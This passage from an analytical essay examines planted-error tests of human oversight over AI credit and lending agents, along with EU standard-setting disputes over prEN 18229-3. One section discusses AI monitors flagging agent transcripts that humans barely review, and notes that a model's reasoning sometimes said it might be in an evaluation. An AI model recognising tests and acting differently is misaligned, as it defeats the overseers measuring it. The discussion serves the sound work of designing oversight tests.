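Testing whether an explanation helps takes more planted errors. To have a good chance of showing that a factor list raised the detection rate from 70% to 80%, the company would need roughly 300 with the list and 300 without it. That is one reason for a standard to require the simpler test of the whole arrangement and leave comparisons of explanations to researchers.

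### What complicates the result

The calculation assumes that each catch is independent, which is wrong if only a few people take the test. Suppose 80% of a bank's officers catch every error and the rest catch none, so the bank's overall rate is 80%. If 14 randomly chosen officers from a large staff each review one planted error, the chance of a perfect score is still 4.4%. If one randomly chosen officer reviews all 14, the chance is 80%, because the test measures only that officer. A requirement would therefore have to set a minimum number of officers as well as errors.

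The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A tester might enter an income of zero for someone with a salary, which almost anyone would notice. Suppose half the system's real mistakes are this obvious and officers catch 95% of them, while the other half are like the translator's case and officers catch 40%. The officers catch 67.5% of real mistakes overall, but if the tester plants only obvious errors, they have a 49% chance of catching all 14. The bank could take the planted errors from past complaints and successful appeals, although those include only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

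Officers who know about the test will look harder, and they will also behave differently if errors are much more common than usual, since an officer who finds three mistakes in the first 20 files will expect more. Secretly planting errors in ordinary work would deal with both problems, provided the software reliably held back every planted refusal and the files didn't belong to real applicants awaiting a decision. But officers might resent secret tests, and the bank would probably have to tell them it sometimes runs such tests.

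An officer could get a perfect score by overturning every refusal, so the test has to count false alarms too. In the example, the other 186 files contain the system's ordinary decisions. If the officers catch all 14 planted errors but also overturn 60 of the other refusals, their perfect score is weak evidence of good oversight. Some of those 60 may be real mistakes that nobody knew about, so someone would have to re-examine them before counting them as false alarms.

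Even a well-designed test doesn't show why officers missed an error. The relevant bank statement may have been missing from the screen, or the officers may have overlooked or misread it. Each cause needs a different remedy. The FDA asks manufacturers to interview participants afterwards to find the cause, and a bank could do the same. If the interviews showed that officers had read the factor list and believed it, training them to find it wouldn't help.

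### Could the test cover agents?

A tester can plant an error in a credit score by putting a wrong number beside a file, but for the lending agent, the tester would have to choose a step to corrupt. For example, the tester could take a recorded run, make the agent open the statements of the translator's closed account at step six, and let it continue from there so that its later actions fit the mistake. The officer would then see the log, and the tester would record whether the officer noticed the wrong account and stopped the email in time.

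Such a test could show how well officers catch that kind of mistake, but it would cover only a few of the ways an agent could fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions that a system built to work without step-by-step instructions might take. It also notes that testing behaviour over many steps takes far more resources than testing single answers, and concludes that people need to assess agents while they run. A good result on planted errors would therefore support a narrower claim for an agent than for a scoring model.

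When an AI monitor screens the agent's work first, the tester has to measure the monitor and the people separately. If the monitor flags 90% of planted errors and people recognise 80% of those they see, the two together catch 72%, even if people review every flag. In practice, people may review very few. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and that people review about 50. If reviewers chose flags at random, the monitors would have to flag about 28,000 planted errors for people to see 14 of them. The choice isn't random, because other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, but a test of the whole chain would still mostly measure the software.

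Pistillo and colleagues propose a minimum standard of transparency, under which developers would report how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents. Such a report would be more useful if it included the results of a planted-error test, with separate figures for the monitors and the human reviewers. To measure the reviewers separately, the developer would need to send some planted cases directly to them. It would also need to check that the monitor hadn't recognised the planted cases as tests, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning sometimes included statements that it might be in an evaluation.

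### Who decides how much is enough

A pass mark of 80% would mean accepting that officers miss up to one wrongful refusal in five. A tester can use statistics to work out how many errors to plant, but not to decide whether that miss rate is acceptable. In Europe, an engineering committee whose minutes aren't public may make that choice or leave it to each provider.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been examining this arrangement. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that large technology companies dominated the drafting of AI standards and that the Commission wasn't making it transparent or balanced enough. Anjinho wrote in the letter that opened the inquiry in September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that CEN and CENELEC would have to deal with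 "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Setting a required detection rate is one such choice.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it monitors the drafting closely but has no power to interfere with the technical content. It also said that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, so the public's right to see finished harmonised standards doesn't cover them, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the drafting committees, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems. That concern is fair, since a committee without such companies might write tests that nobody can run, but it is a weaker argument for secrecy, because the companies' experts could contribute just as much if the public knew whom they worked for.

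Outsiders can't easily check who dominates the committee. The Commission holds no official figures and cites a questionnaire by one of the committee's own task groups, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. ETUC reports that around 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, including people from groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses. These counts don't show who wrote a clause or had a number removed from it. The translator's interests probably reach the committee mainly through ANEC, the consumer organisation, which the Commission says has experts in every working group.

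The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, welcomed the Commission's reply in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, but wrote that important issues remained. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness while CEN and CENELEC are still drafting. By November she was calling for more openness herself. Her inquiry is about how the committee works, so it won't settle what an overseer has to be able to do.

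The Commission has more influence over that than its reply might suggest. It can refuse to cite a standard that fails its checklist, in which case following the standard gives providers no presumption of conformity. It could also write "common specifications" itself, although in February it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gap. If the clause on automation bias in prEN 18229-3 lets each provider choose the errors, participants and pass mark for its test, the Commission would have grounds to send the standard back, because reviewers using the checklist are meant to look for arbitrary choices.
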